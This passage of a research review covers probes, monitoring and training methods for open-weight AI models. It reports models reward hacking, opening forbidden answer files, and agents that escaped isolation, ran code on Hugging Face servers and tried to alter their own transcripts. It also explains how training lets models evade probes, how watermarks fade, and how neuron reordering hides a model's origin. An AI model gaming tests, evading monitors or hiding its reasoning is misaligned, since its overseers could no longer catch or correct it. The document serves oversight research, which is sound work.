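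The most consistent repair was reward shaping, which changes the training objective instead of the data. If r is the reward for an answer and s is a score for how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, training uses

r′ = r − λs,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Adding λs instead strengthens a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests. The score can come from a sparse autoencoder feature or a probe. Filtering can only stop a model from learning from bad pairs, while reward shaping can teach it more caution than the data contains. It increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across the four models, without more refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the gain in general ability.

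Narrower behaviours were harder to repair. Preference training on Dolci also made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, to invent web links on sensitive subjects, to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The best repair reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial.

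In the fan fiction case, the team removed the matching preference pairs, but preference training still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. They could not have found this likely cause if Ai2 had published only its preference data.

### Behaviours with no obvious source

Some behaviours may not come from any small set of examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that appear during Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples using several methods, including variants of Goodfire's earlier method. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most of the behaviours,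 this worked no better than removing random examples.

Only about 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible for it didn't make the model use it less. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce bold type either. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to act like an assistant in mid-training, and that almost any further chat training brings out the associated habits. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, which supports this explanation.

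Refusal was the exception. Training on coding problems did not increase it, removing the flagged examples reduced it, and adding flagged examples to the coding data brought it back. This agrees with the OLMo 2 result and is encouraging for safety, since refusal is one of the behaviours developers most want to control. However, the experiment was small, using 1% of the data and training only added weights. It also covered supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly contradict what Bhalla and colleagues found for preference training.

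### The claim about Kimi K3 and GLM

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, has said the company repeated predictive data debugging at the scale of Kimi K3 and GLM, according to the notes to a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. The notes include no figures. The largest model in Bhalla and colleagues' paper has 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many. The claim is plausible because the method mainly requires access to a model's activations, but too little evidence has been published so far to judge it.

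It is also unclear what Goodfire repeated on Kimi K3. Goodfire would need Moonshot's data to predict what the model learned from Moonshot's preference training. It could instead have used Kimi K3 to analyse another dataset and then fine-tuned the model on it. That would show that the method works on very large models and would be useful to companies that customise them, but it would not explain the behaviour of the released model.

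### What open data makes possible

Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model that came with the necessary data and checkpoints. Moonshot could run the same analysis privately and fix what it found, but outsiders would have to trust its account, as they do with the filtering of K3.1 Pro. With OLMo, outsiders can look up the pairs that Goodfire blames and retrain the model without them.

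Even with open data, someone has to notice the problem. The method can find behaviours that nobody thought to test for, but it compares more than 400,000 combinations of data and feature clusters. People will read only the most prominent of these, and they have to recognise any harmful patterns among them. If the sparse autoencoder has no feature for a behaviour, the method will probably miss it.

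A repair also doesn't fix older copies of Olmo or stop anyone from deliberately removing the refusals it restores. The method is therefore most useful for preventing accidental harm, which matters for the many businesses that fine-tune open models without meaning to weaken their safeguards.

Goodfire published its paper and an online viewer of the Dolci clusters. It also sells related tools through Silico, a research platform that costs $1,000 a month, so it has a commercial interest in the results. No outside group appears to have repeated its Olmo 3 repairs, though Ai2's public data and checkpoints would let one try. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking of the OLMo 2 data took only 36 hours on a single consumer graphics card, but retraining the model takes more computing power.

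## Monitoring a model from the inside at the host: Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire

Data debugging helps a developer before it releases a model. After the release, a host can monitor the model's activations as well as its text while it runs. In September 2026, Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire began a partnership on the safety of open-weight models. Activation monitors have the most results of any part of this work so far.

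Base Labs is the research arm of Baseten, a San Francisco model host founded in 2019 that offers models including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Hugging Face runs the model hub. In July, unwatched OpenAI agents ran code on dozens of its servers while trying to find out how to cheat on a hacking test. Goodfire has expertise in reading model activations.

Anyone hosting Kimi K3 has good reason to add their own monitor. When CAISI and AISI tested the model, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks, according to NIST. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

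### What Base Labs promised

Base Labs' *Our research agenda* says that the company will build a "safety stack" for open models. The stack is meant to deal with unwanted traits such as censorship and trigger words, which make a model switch to some hidden behaviour. It would also use constitutional alignment, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, to bring models closer to the values of "American open-source". This second goal is closer to customisation, because removing a hidden trigger makes a model safer for almost everyone, while a buyer in Jakarta may see no gain in safety from replacing one country's values with another's.

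The agenda also promises to publish practice environments for reinforcement learning, training data made from them, and the recipes. Base Labs' *A note from the lab* goes further, stating "We publish without exception" and including negative results. However, the company only hopes to make its methods and data public "whenever possible".

If Base Labs publishes a working monitor for Kimi K3, an attacker can run the model and the monitor on their own hardware and reword a request until it passes, without the host seeing the failed attempts. If Base Labs keeps the monitor private, outsiders can't check how often it is wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and the error rates while each host keeps its own version private, though a skilled attacker could use the method to build a similar monitor and practise on that.

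Before the partnership, Baseten's researchers mostly published work on training and efficiency, such as how to choose learning rates and shrink a model's working memory by a factor of 200. The safety results since then rely on Goodfire's methods: a September study of reward hacking, October monitors for Kimi K3 and a November training method.

### The partners' commercial interests

Base Labs openly says that many organisations hesitate to use open models because they don't trust them. Baseten earns money when organisations do use them. It raised $1.5 billion in June, according to *Baseten* (2026), a post by Blackbird, one of the investors, and now gives its valuation as $13 billion. Hugging Face lists Baseten among the hosts its users can run models on, so the two were already doing business together. Goodfire, which sells its interpretability tools, raised money in February at a valuation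 of $1.25 billion, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

Nvidia has ties to two of the three. It has invested in Baseten, and on 3 September it confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. Nvidia sells the processors that hosts run open models on, so it gains when more companies decide these models are safe to use.

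The partners also have links to the closed laboratories. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Baseten sells access to open models through OpenAI's marketplace for businesses, according to Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026). All three partners benefit if monitoring proves cheap and effective, so independent measurements would be more valuable than usual, though these interests don't make the results wrong.

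### How a probe works

The monitors use probes, small classifiers that read activations. Building a simple one takes two sets of examples. For reward hacking, one set might contain transcripts in which a model cheats on a programming task and the other transcripts in which it solves the task honestly. The model reads both sets, and a program records the activation z at one chosen layer, which is a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. It then calculates

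μ₊ = the average of z over the cheating examples
μ₋ = the average of z over the honest examples
v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

Dividing by the length of the difference makes v a pure direction. For a new activation z, the score is the dot product

s = v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_d z_d,

where d is the number of entries in z. The monitor flags the activation if s is above a threshold τ.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the cheating examples averaged (4, 3) and the honest ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The cheating average scores 4.8 and the honest average −0.2, so a natural threshold τ is the midpoint, 2.3. A new activation of (2, 3) scores 3.6, so the monitor flags it. Lowering τ catches more cheating but also flags more honest work.

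The monitor scores each of the thousands of tokens in a transcript, so it also needs a rule for combining the scores. If it averages them, one harmful step in a long session may barely change the result. If it takes the highest score, it will catch that step, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm.

The direction v reflects every difference between the two sets. If the cheating transcripts were longer or used more file commands, the probe would partly detect length or file commands. Using realistic examples can reduce this problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sampled answers from models that had already learned to hack during training, labeled them with an automatic checker, and tested the probes on held-out answers. This method works only for hacks that someone has already seen and knows how to check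 for.

Scoring a token takes a few thousand multiplications, compared with the billions the model performs to produce it. Collecting the activations is harder. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them for three billion tokens would take about a year, according to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, so the company modified SGLang, an open-source program that hosts use to run large models quickly. Such programs process many customers' requests together, so the monitor has to track which activations belong to which customer.

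Probes also suit hosts that don't store prompts or responses, such as Baseten on Microsoft's Foundry platform, because the host only needs to keep the probe's score.

### Reward hacking in three open models

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents the September study. The team ran Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

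These numbers are so high partly because the definition is broad. It covers copying a memorised solution word for word when the instructions ask the model to solve the problem itself, which is clearly cheating, but also reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. A programmer who wonders what the tests will check may still write a correct program. The study is good evidence that open models often pay attention to how they will be scored, but if many runs qualified only through such reasoning, the share of runs with actual cheating must be lower than the headline figures.

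Hosts have a practical interest in monitoring models even without an attack. For example, a coding agent that special-cases the tests gives the customer a program that doesn't work and reports that it does.

The team calculated the probe's direction as a difference of averages from simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represented, it searched ordinary internet text for the highest-scoring passages. One was about manufacturers that design computers to do well on a speed test without being fast in normal use. Another was about an image program that hid information in its output so that it could recover it later. Neither resembles the code examples, which makes it more likely that the direction represents gaming a measure in general and not some quirk of the synthetic code. "Know" is still a strong word for the title, because the results show that a certain pattern accompanies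 reward hacking, which can happen without anything like awareness.

The main alternative to probes is a second language model that reads the first model's written reasoning and judges whether it is cheating. Goodfire calls this slow and prohibitively expensive at scale. The written reasoning can also leave out what matters, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter their own transcripts. According to Goodfire, the probes caught hacks that these monitors missed and worked well beyond the examples used to build them.

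That is a good argument for adding probes, but a weaker one for replacing the other monitors. Two imperfect monitors will nearly always catch some different cases, so a fair comparison would set both to the same false-positive rate and also count the hacks that only the reasoning monitor caught. Someone also has to decide which monitor is right when they disagree. A probe's mistakes are harder to spot because it gives only a number, while a reasoning monitor can point to the sentence that revealed the hack.

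### The monitors for Kimi K3

In October 2026 the work moved from benchmarks to detecting malicious use of a hosted model. The monitors for Kimi K3 had a detection rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%, and they slowed the model by less than 2%. They cost $185 per million exchanges, while the alternatives cost $5,420 and about $200,000. A probe is cheaper because it reuses computation the host has already done, whereas a separate language model has to read the whole exchange again.

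Another reported pair of figures is 94% detection with 8.7% false positives. The two pairs could come from the same monitor at different thresholds, since lowering a probe's threshold raises both rates, but tests on different material could also produce a similar gap. If the thresholds differ, the higher one looks better for most hosts, because the lower one detects very little more and raises many more false alarms.

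How useful these rates are depends on how rare malicious use is. If p is the share of sessions that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p)).

Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are malicious.

| | 93% detection, 5.5% false positives | 94% detection, 8.7% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions caught, out of 100 | 93 | 94 |
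| Harmless sessions flagged, out of 999,900 | About 55,000 | About 87,000 |
| Real cases among the flags | One in about 590 | One in about 930 |

With the looser setting, the host catches one more malicious session and flags about 32,000 more harmless ones. Even with the stricter setting, the host can't simply block every session the probe flags, because it would turn away one harmless session in 18. The false alarms probably aren't spread evenly across users. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses sends requests that resemble an attacker's, so the monitor may flag it often.

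A probe with the same rates would be much more useful where the behaviour is common. If 1% of sessions were malicious, about one in seven of its flags would be correct. In a training run where half the attempts are hacks, about 94% would be. This is one reason probes are better suited to catching reward hacking than to catching rare malicious use.

A host can also combine evidence from several sessions. If errors were independent, a harmless customer would have a 43% chance of being flagged at least once in ten sessions, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flagged five or more times. A malicious customer would almost always be flagged at least five times. In practice errors are not independent, since the security company above would be flagged in most of its sessions. Counting flags per account would still clear most ordinary users, and the host could do it by storing only scores,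 not text.

### What second-stage review adds

The usual solution is to have a more expensive reviewer read only the sessions that the cheap probe flags. The most expensive alternative costs $200,000 per million exchanges, or 20 cents each, which is about a thousand times as much as the probe. Using it on only the 55,000 or so flagged sessions would cost about $11,000, assuming each session is a single exchange.

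Suppose this reviewer recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. It would pass on about 84 real cases and 550 false alarms, so roughly one in seven or eight would be real. A small team of people could look at all of them. In practice the reviewer would probably do worse, because the harmless sessions that reach it are the ones that look suspicious.

Reviewing only flagged sessions can't catch the seven malicious ones that the probe missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's own closed models in which probes flag traffic and a language model reviews it. OpenAI sets the probes to flag too much rather than too little, and also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the unflagged traffic, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). In the example above, that sample would add about 47,000 sessions and nearly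 double the reviewer's work, but it would include any of the seven missed sessions only about a third of the time. The sample is more useful for estimating what the probes miss, which a company can't learn from flagged sessions alone.

After the reviewer, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person. When OpenAI replayed the July attack through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. In a real case in September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person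 started looking at it three minutes later.

A host of open models can copy the first two layers fairly easily, but the later ones need records, which a host that has promised to store nothing doesn't have. It could review a flagged session while the text is still in memory, or ask customers to let it keep flagged sessions for a few days. Some customers would refuse, and those who want to avoid monitoring altogether can use another host or run the model themselves.

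### Using the score as a training reward

A monitor can only catch a model that already misbehaves. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the Goodfire team used probe scores during training to discourage misbehaviour. The training program subtracts a multiple of the probe score from the ordinary reward, as in Goodfire's repairs of preference training.

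The main test used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and a number puzzle called Countdown. The model reads some numbers from a file and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the answer, and the prompt tells the model not to open it. A correct solution on the first attempt earns a reward of 1, on the second 0.9, and so on down towards 0.8, while failure earns nothing. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so the model can earn the full reward either by noticing this or by opening the forbidden file.

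The model made 32 runs for each puzzle. The training program took the highest probe score in each run, measured how far it was above or below the group's average, and subtracted that difference from the reward. After Countdown, the team tested the models on chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, without training them on chess.

| Model | Countdown: opened the file | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: opened the file | Chess: solved honestly |
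|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | Near 0% | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model's activations | Near 0% | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 71% |

Ordinary training taught the model to cheat within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction didn't help, so the benefit came from what the probe detects rather than from disturbing the training. Throwing out every run in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three attempts. The chess result is the most encouraging because it suggests that the model learned something broader than avoiding one file. Both tasks still offer the same kind of shortcut, an answer file next to the problem, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of hacks.

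The team also tried to make two models less harmful: Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed by abliteration. The reward consisted only of the penalty. On a standard set of harmful requests, both models' harmfulness scores fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, where 0 is harmless. The trained models also declined 14% to 20% of safe requests that sound dangerous, compared with 2% for the original models. After much longer training, they produced moralising speeches and repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless.

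For sycophancy, the team penalised something slightly different. Ai2's preference training makes OLMo 3 more likely to abandon its answer when a user objects, but a language model judged less than 1% of the training examples to be sycophantic, so filtering them barely helped. Fel and colleagues instead penalised how much the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction. If m is the strength of that preference, the penalty is the average of

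[(∇m · v)(z · v)]².

The first factor measures how much m changes when the activation moves along v, and the second measures how far the activation already lies in that direction. The penalty is zero if either factor is zero, so a model can avoid it by not using the concept or by no longer representing it. In models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training and preserved most of the gains in ability. It is useful for behaviours that no small set of examples seems to cause, which data debugging handles badly.

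### The worry about teaching models to evade probes

Many safety researchers think that developers should never train on a monitor's output. Penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects rewards a model for stopping, but also for hacking in ways that the monitor can't detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works well early in training may no longer detect hacks by the end. The model would then still be hacking, but the developer would have no working monitor and might believe that the training had succeeded.

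Whether this happens with probes depends a lot on how the score enters the training. Simplified, the gradient of the penalty has two parts:

E[s ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s].

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes the answer y, and s is the probe's score for that answer. The first part makes high-scoring answers less likely, which changes what the model does. The second part lowers the score of the same answer by changing its activations, which is the most direct way to fool a probe. A developer can leave out the second part by treating the score as a fixed number during each update.

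In the Countdown experiment, Fel and colleagues tested the original probe on new examples after 150 updates. With both parts of the gradient, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Without the second part, it was still 87% to 90%. The same thing happened with harmful answers. After the longest run that trained through the probe, the original probe scored harmful answers lower than safe ones.

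The team answers the objection by saying that the information was still there. When it built a new probe from the trained model's activations, accuracy on Countdown returned to 97% or 98%, even with both parts of the gradient. Training had moved the concept to another direction.

The paper also shows that this reply doesn't cover every case, because a model can encode a concept so that no single direction reveals it. Suppose that cheating produces activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and honest work produces (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both sets average (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is zero and the method in this section finds nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for cheating and −1 for honest work, and a later layer of the model can do that multiplication. In a small artificial network, the team repeatedly removed the direction that carried an unwanted concept. When they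 did this at least once every ten steps, the network learned this kind of encoding. Ordinary probes then found almost nothing, although the network still used the concept with nearly full accuracy and a nonlinear probe could still read it.

So the reply works if someone keeps rebuilding the probes and also tries more complex ones. Both require labelled examples of the behaviour from the newly trained model. These are easy to get in Countdown, where a program can check whether the model opened the file, but much harder to get for deception or for a hack no one has thought of, which are the cases where a developer most needs the probe. A host that bought a probe for one version of a model would also need to retest it on the next version, particularly if the developer had trained against a similar probe.

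Calculating the score with a separate, frozen model removes the most direct route to evasion, because training can't change that model's activations. But the trained model can still learn to write text that the frozen model scores incorrectly. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath accepted the general worry about evasion and agreed that "paranoia is a way of life" in this field.

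Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT that avoids the penalty. It applies gradient routing, the technique behind AE Studio's removable modules, to reward hacking. When a monitor detects a hack, the training program confines what the model learns from it to a set of added weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. In their experiments, this also removed hacks that the monitor had missed, presumably for the same reason that AE Studio's modules absorb unlabelled text. GRAFT puts less pressure on the model to hide its hacks than Goodfire's method does, but it is no better established, because the experiments used small models and simple monitors.

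The largest open question for Goodfire is whether its method will work on larger models. The models in its tests are about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth. Thomas Fel, one of the paper's lead researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. Larger models might also evade the probes in more complicated ways. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough", depending on whether the benefits justify the work of finding and interpreting the patterns. She commented on the manuscript before publication, so she isn't a complete outsider.

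### What others can repeat

Goodfire published papers on both the reward-hacking study and the training method, and released code for the training method. The training experiments are the easiest to check, because they use small open models and tasks that a university group could run. Repeating them would also be useful, because the Countdown results are averages of three runs and many of the results on harmful answers come from a single run.

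The Kimi K3 monitors are harder to check. The weights are public, so another group can calculate its own directions and measure their error rates, but confirming the 93% and 5.5% figures requires the same test exchanges. The false-positive rate on real traffic could still be quite different, and only a host can measure it. Base Labs has promised to publish negative results, and a good first report would cover how many of its customers' sessions the monitors flag and how many of those flags are correct. No outside group appears to have repeated any of the three results so far.

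## Where a released model can be watched, and where it cannot

A host can monitor only the traffic on its own machines, and people also copy open models, modify them and run them in private. The developer of a closed model can see much more of how people use it, which makes that developer's view a useful standard for judging how much anyone can see of an open model's use.

### What a closed developer can see

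Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

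The investigators could combine the text of a request with the institution it named, the servers that hid the user's location, and links to other accounts. In another case, they traced an account's logins to proxies that a banned network of fake accounts had also used. They also searched 30 days of past use linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

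A single request often reveals too little to tell whether the user means harm. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the research focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of the biologists meant harm. In a fraud case, a studio ran more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and its instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic concludes that it needs information about accounts and institutions, as well as some stored data.

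Banning accounts only partly works. The operator of the scientists' platform was back within days. Bans can also affect innocent customers. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the cause was apparently a false positive.

The layered monitoring system OpenAI described in October 2026 mainly watches for misbehaviour by the company's own models. A version of it also covers customers who use tools with the models OpenAI rates Critical for cyber risk. According to Diario TI, this version can pause a conversation but does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API, but not through its Chat Completions API.

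Even at OpenAI, false alarms limit how many alerts people can follow up. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night, and those from most other traffic wait for office hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that because the probes are so sensitive, frontier training and internal coding traffic skip them and go straight to a language model for review. Outside reviewers found gaps in an earlier version of the system, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. A host with fewer staff will probably find monitoring at least as hard.

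### The host

A provider that hosts open models sees live traffic and can block requests or ban customers, just as a closed developer can. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers, reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both described misuse monitors that use probes first and a language model for the harder cases. In DeepMind's work on hacking, known jailbreaks still got past every method more than 1% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, which gives hosts another reason to count flagged requests per account.

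However, hosts often can't review past sessions. Baseten stores no text from its Microsoft Foundry customers, so it couldn't search for people who split their work across sessions. Anthropic describes a weapons team in Yemen that did this with its work on rocket guidance so that no single session revealed the full purpose. A host that kept only a score for each session might see only low scores in such a case. It would also have trouble judging an appeal from a customer it had banned by mistake, unless the customer had kept a copy of the conversation.

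Some people use zero-data-retention services to hide misuse. The platform in Anthropic's first case used one to conceal its content, and its users still reached Claude through such services after the bans. But many customers have good reasons to want their data deleted, such as medical confidentiality, so asking for zero retention isn't suspicious in itself. A host could offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked.

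Customers can also be difficult to identify. Microsoft bills the users of Baseten's service on Foundry, so Baseten may know less about them than Microsoft does, even though Baseten runs the model. Resellers make identification harder. One account in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

Hosts have limited commercial reasons to monitor strictly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer an open model, and that competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host that adds a monitor must pay for it and deal with complaints about false alarms, while its customers can get the same model elsewhere.

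Customers can't easily check what a host does with their requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some requests to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, one Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. Anthropic competes with both companies, so its account needs outside confirmation. If it is right, Anthropic, an American company, could see requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model.

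### The hub

A hub can delete a model's listing or require people to identify themselves before downloading the model, but it can't recall downloaded copies or see how people use them.

Hugging Face's thousands of "abliterated" models are easy to find because the people who uploaded them put the word in the name or description. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. If a hub removed them all, people could make them again from the original weights and upload them under other names. Removal would still make them harder for casual users to find, but it would also inconvenience researchers who use models without refusals to test for dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

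To enforce a rule against renamed copies, a hub has to recognise a modified model from the file itself.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a property that identifies a model and its modified copies. A watermark is a signal that the developer deliberately adds to the weights or to the text the model writes. The two overlap, since developers also add some fingerprints deliberately.

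The simplest fingerprint compares the weights directly. If θ and θ′ are the lists of weights of two models with the same design, their cosine similarity is

cos(θ, θ′) = (θ · θ′) / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖).

The similarity is 1 for identical models and usually close to 0 for models trained separately from different random starting points. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly. A change 5% as long as θ and at right angles to it still leaves the similarity at about 0.999. A hub could therefore recognise most ordinary fine-tuned copies, even under new names.

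Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the neurons in a layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match. The model gives the same answers, but a direct comparison of its weights with the original's fails. The checker can then search for the matching order or compare quantities that don't depend on it. Comparing weights cannot identify a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two share no weights.

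An investigator who can only send questions to a model needs another method. Before release, the developer can train the model to give particular answers to secret prompts, such as strings of unrelated words. The investigator sends these prompts to the suspected copy and counts the matches. Suppose there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of matching each. If fine-tuning erased seven of the answers, the remaining three would still be strong evidence, since an unrelated model would match three or more only about once in eight million tests.

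This kind of fingerprint can still identify a model after fading a good deal, but only if the person running the copy doesn't know about it. A filter could reject strange prompts, and anyone who learned the secret answers could train the model to stop giving them. The developer also has to deposit the prompts with a third party beforehand. Otherwise, it could search a competitor's model for unusual answers and claim to have planted them.

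Text watermarks work through word choice. A secret rule divides the model's vocabulary in half, with a different division at each token, and the model slightly favours one half. In ordinary text, about half of the tokens fall in the favoured half. If g of T tokens do, the strength of the evidence is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2).

If 130 of a passage's 200 tokens come from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favours, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance in less than one in 50,000 unwatermarked passages. The developer of a closed model can apply the watermarking rule on its own servers. With an open model, the user controls the program that chooses the tokens and can switch the rule off, so the developer has to train the preference into the weights. Further fine-tuning can then weaken it. If the favoured share fell from 65% to 53%, z for the same length of text would be about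 0.8, and an investigator would need 5,000 tokens instead of 200 for the same confidence. A large spam campaign might provide that much text, but a single threatening email would not.

Casper and colleagues found in 2026 that watermarks in a model's weights tend to fade after fine-tuning or compression, which suggests that watermarks are better for tracing careless users than determined ones. A hub could find most renamed copies by checking each new upload against only the few hundred most popular base models, instead of comparing every pair of models.

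A match establishes which model a copy came from, but not who modified the copy or whether the changes made it more dangerous. A hub that wants to remove unsafe copies still has to test them.

### The self-hosted copy

Only the operator can monitor a self-hosted copy, and many operators have good reasons to do so. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers, for example, wants to know if an agent starts copying patient records.

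Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes a free program from Asymptote Labs that records what coding agents do on a company's computers, including the commands they run and the files they change. It supports tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but a company could keep a similar log for an agent based on an open model. The log stays on the company's machines unless the company sends it elsewhere, and the company can leave out the text of prompts. Asymptote's chief executive, Justin D'Souza, says there is still no standard set of rules for detecting suspicious activity because the industry has no common format for these records. Each company therefore has to decide for itself which activity is suspicious.

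### gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST

An operator can also have a second model check the content. In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters that classify text according to a policy the operator writes. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that builds safety tools smaller platforms can share. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST in February 2025 and that it has $27 million. ROOST helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and worked on the documentation. Its tests weren't fully independent because OpenAI is one of its founders.

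An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe, without ever seeing the rules they applied. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the new models instead receive the policy and the content together, then return a decision and the reasoning behind it. A company running a coding assistant might write this policy:

- Flag requests for code that breaks into a system the user has no permission to test.
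- Allow explanations of published security flaws and tests of the user's own software.

The company could then submit each conversation along with these rules. If the model flagged too many students asking about old flaws, the company could read the reasoning, add a sentence to the policy and try again the same day. Changing an ordinary classifier would require new examples and more training.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models with the gpt-oss models they came from, with GPT-5 Thinking, and with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool OpenAI modelled them on. The figures are percentages.

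| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

In the first test, the model receives several policies at once and has to classify the text correctly under every one. A score of 46.3% can therefore reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, for example, the model would be right about 93% of the time on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single one is unknown.

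The other two tests use F1, which combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, and the detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The extra training improved F1 by about two to four points, a much smaller gain than on the first test. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on these two tests, which helps operators with limited hardware. But F1 does not measure the false-positive rate on real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer than in a test set.

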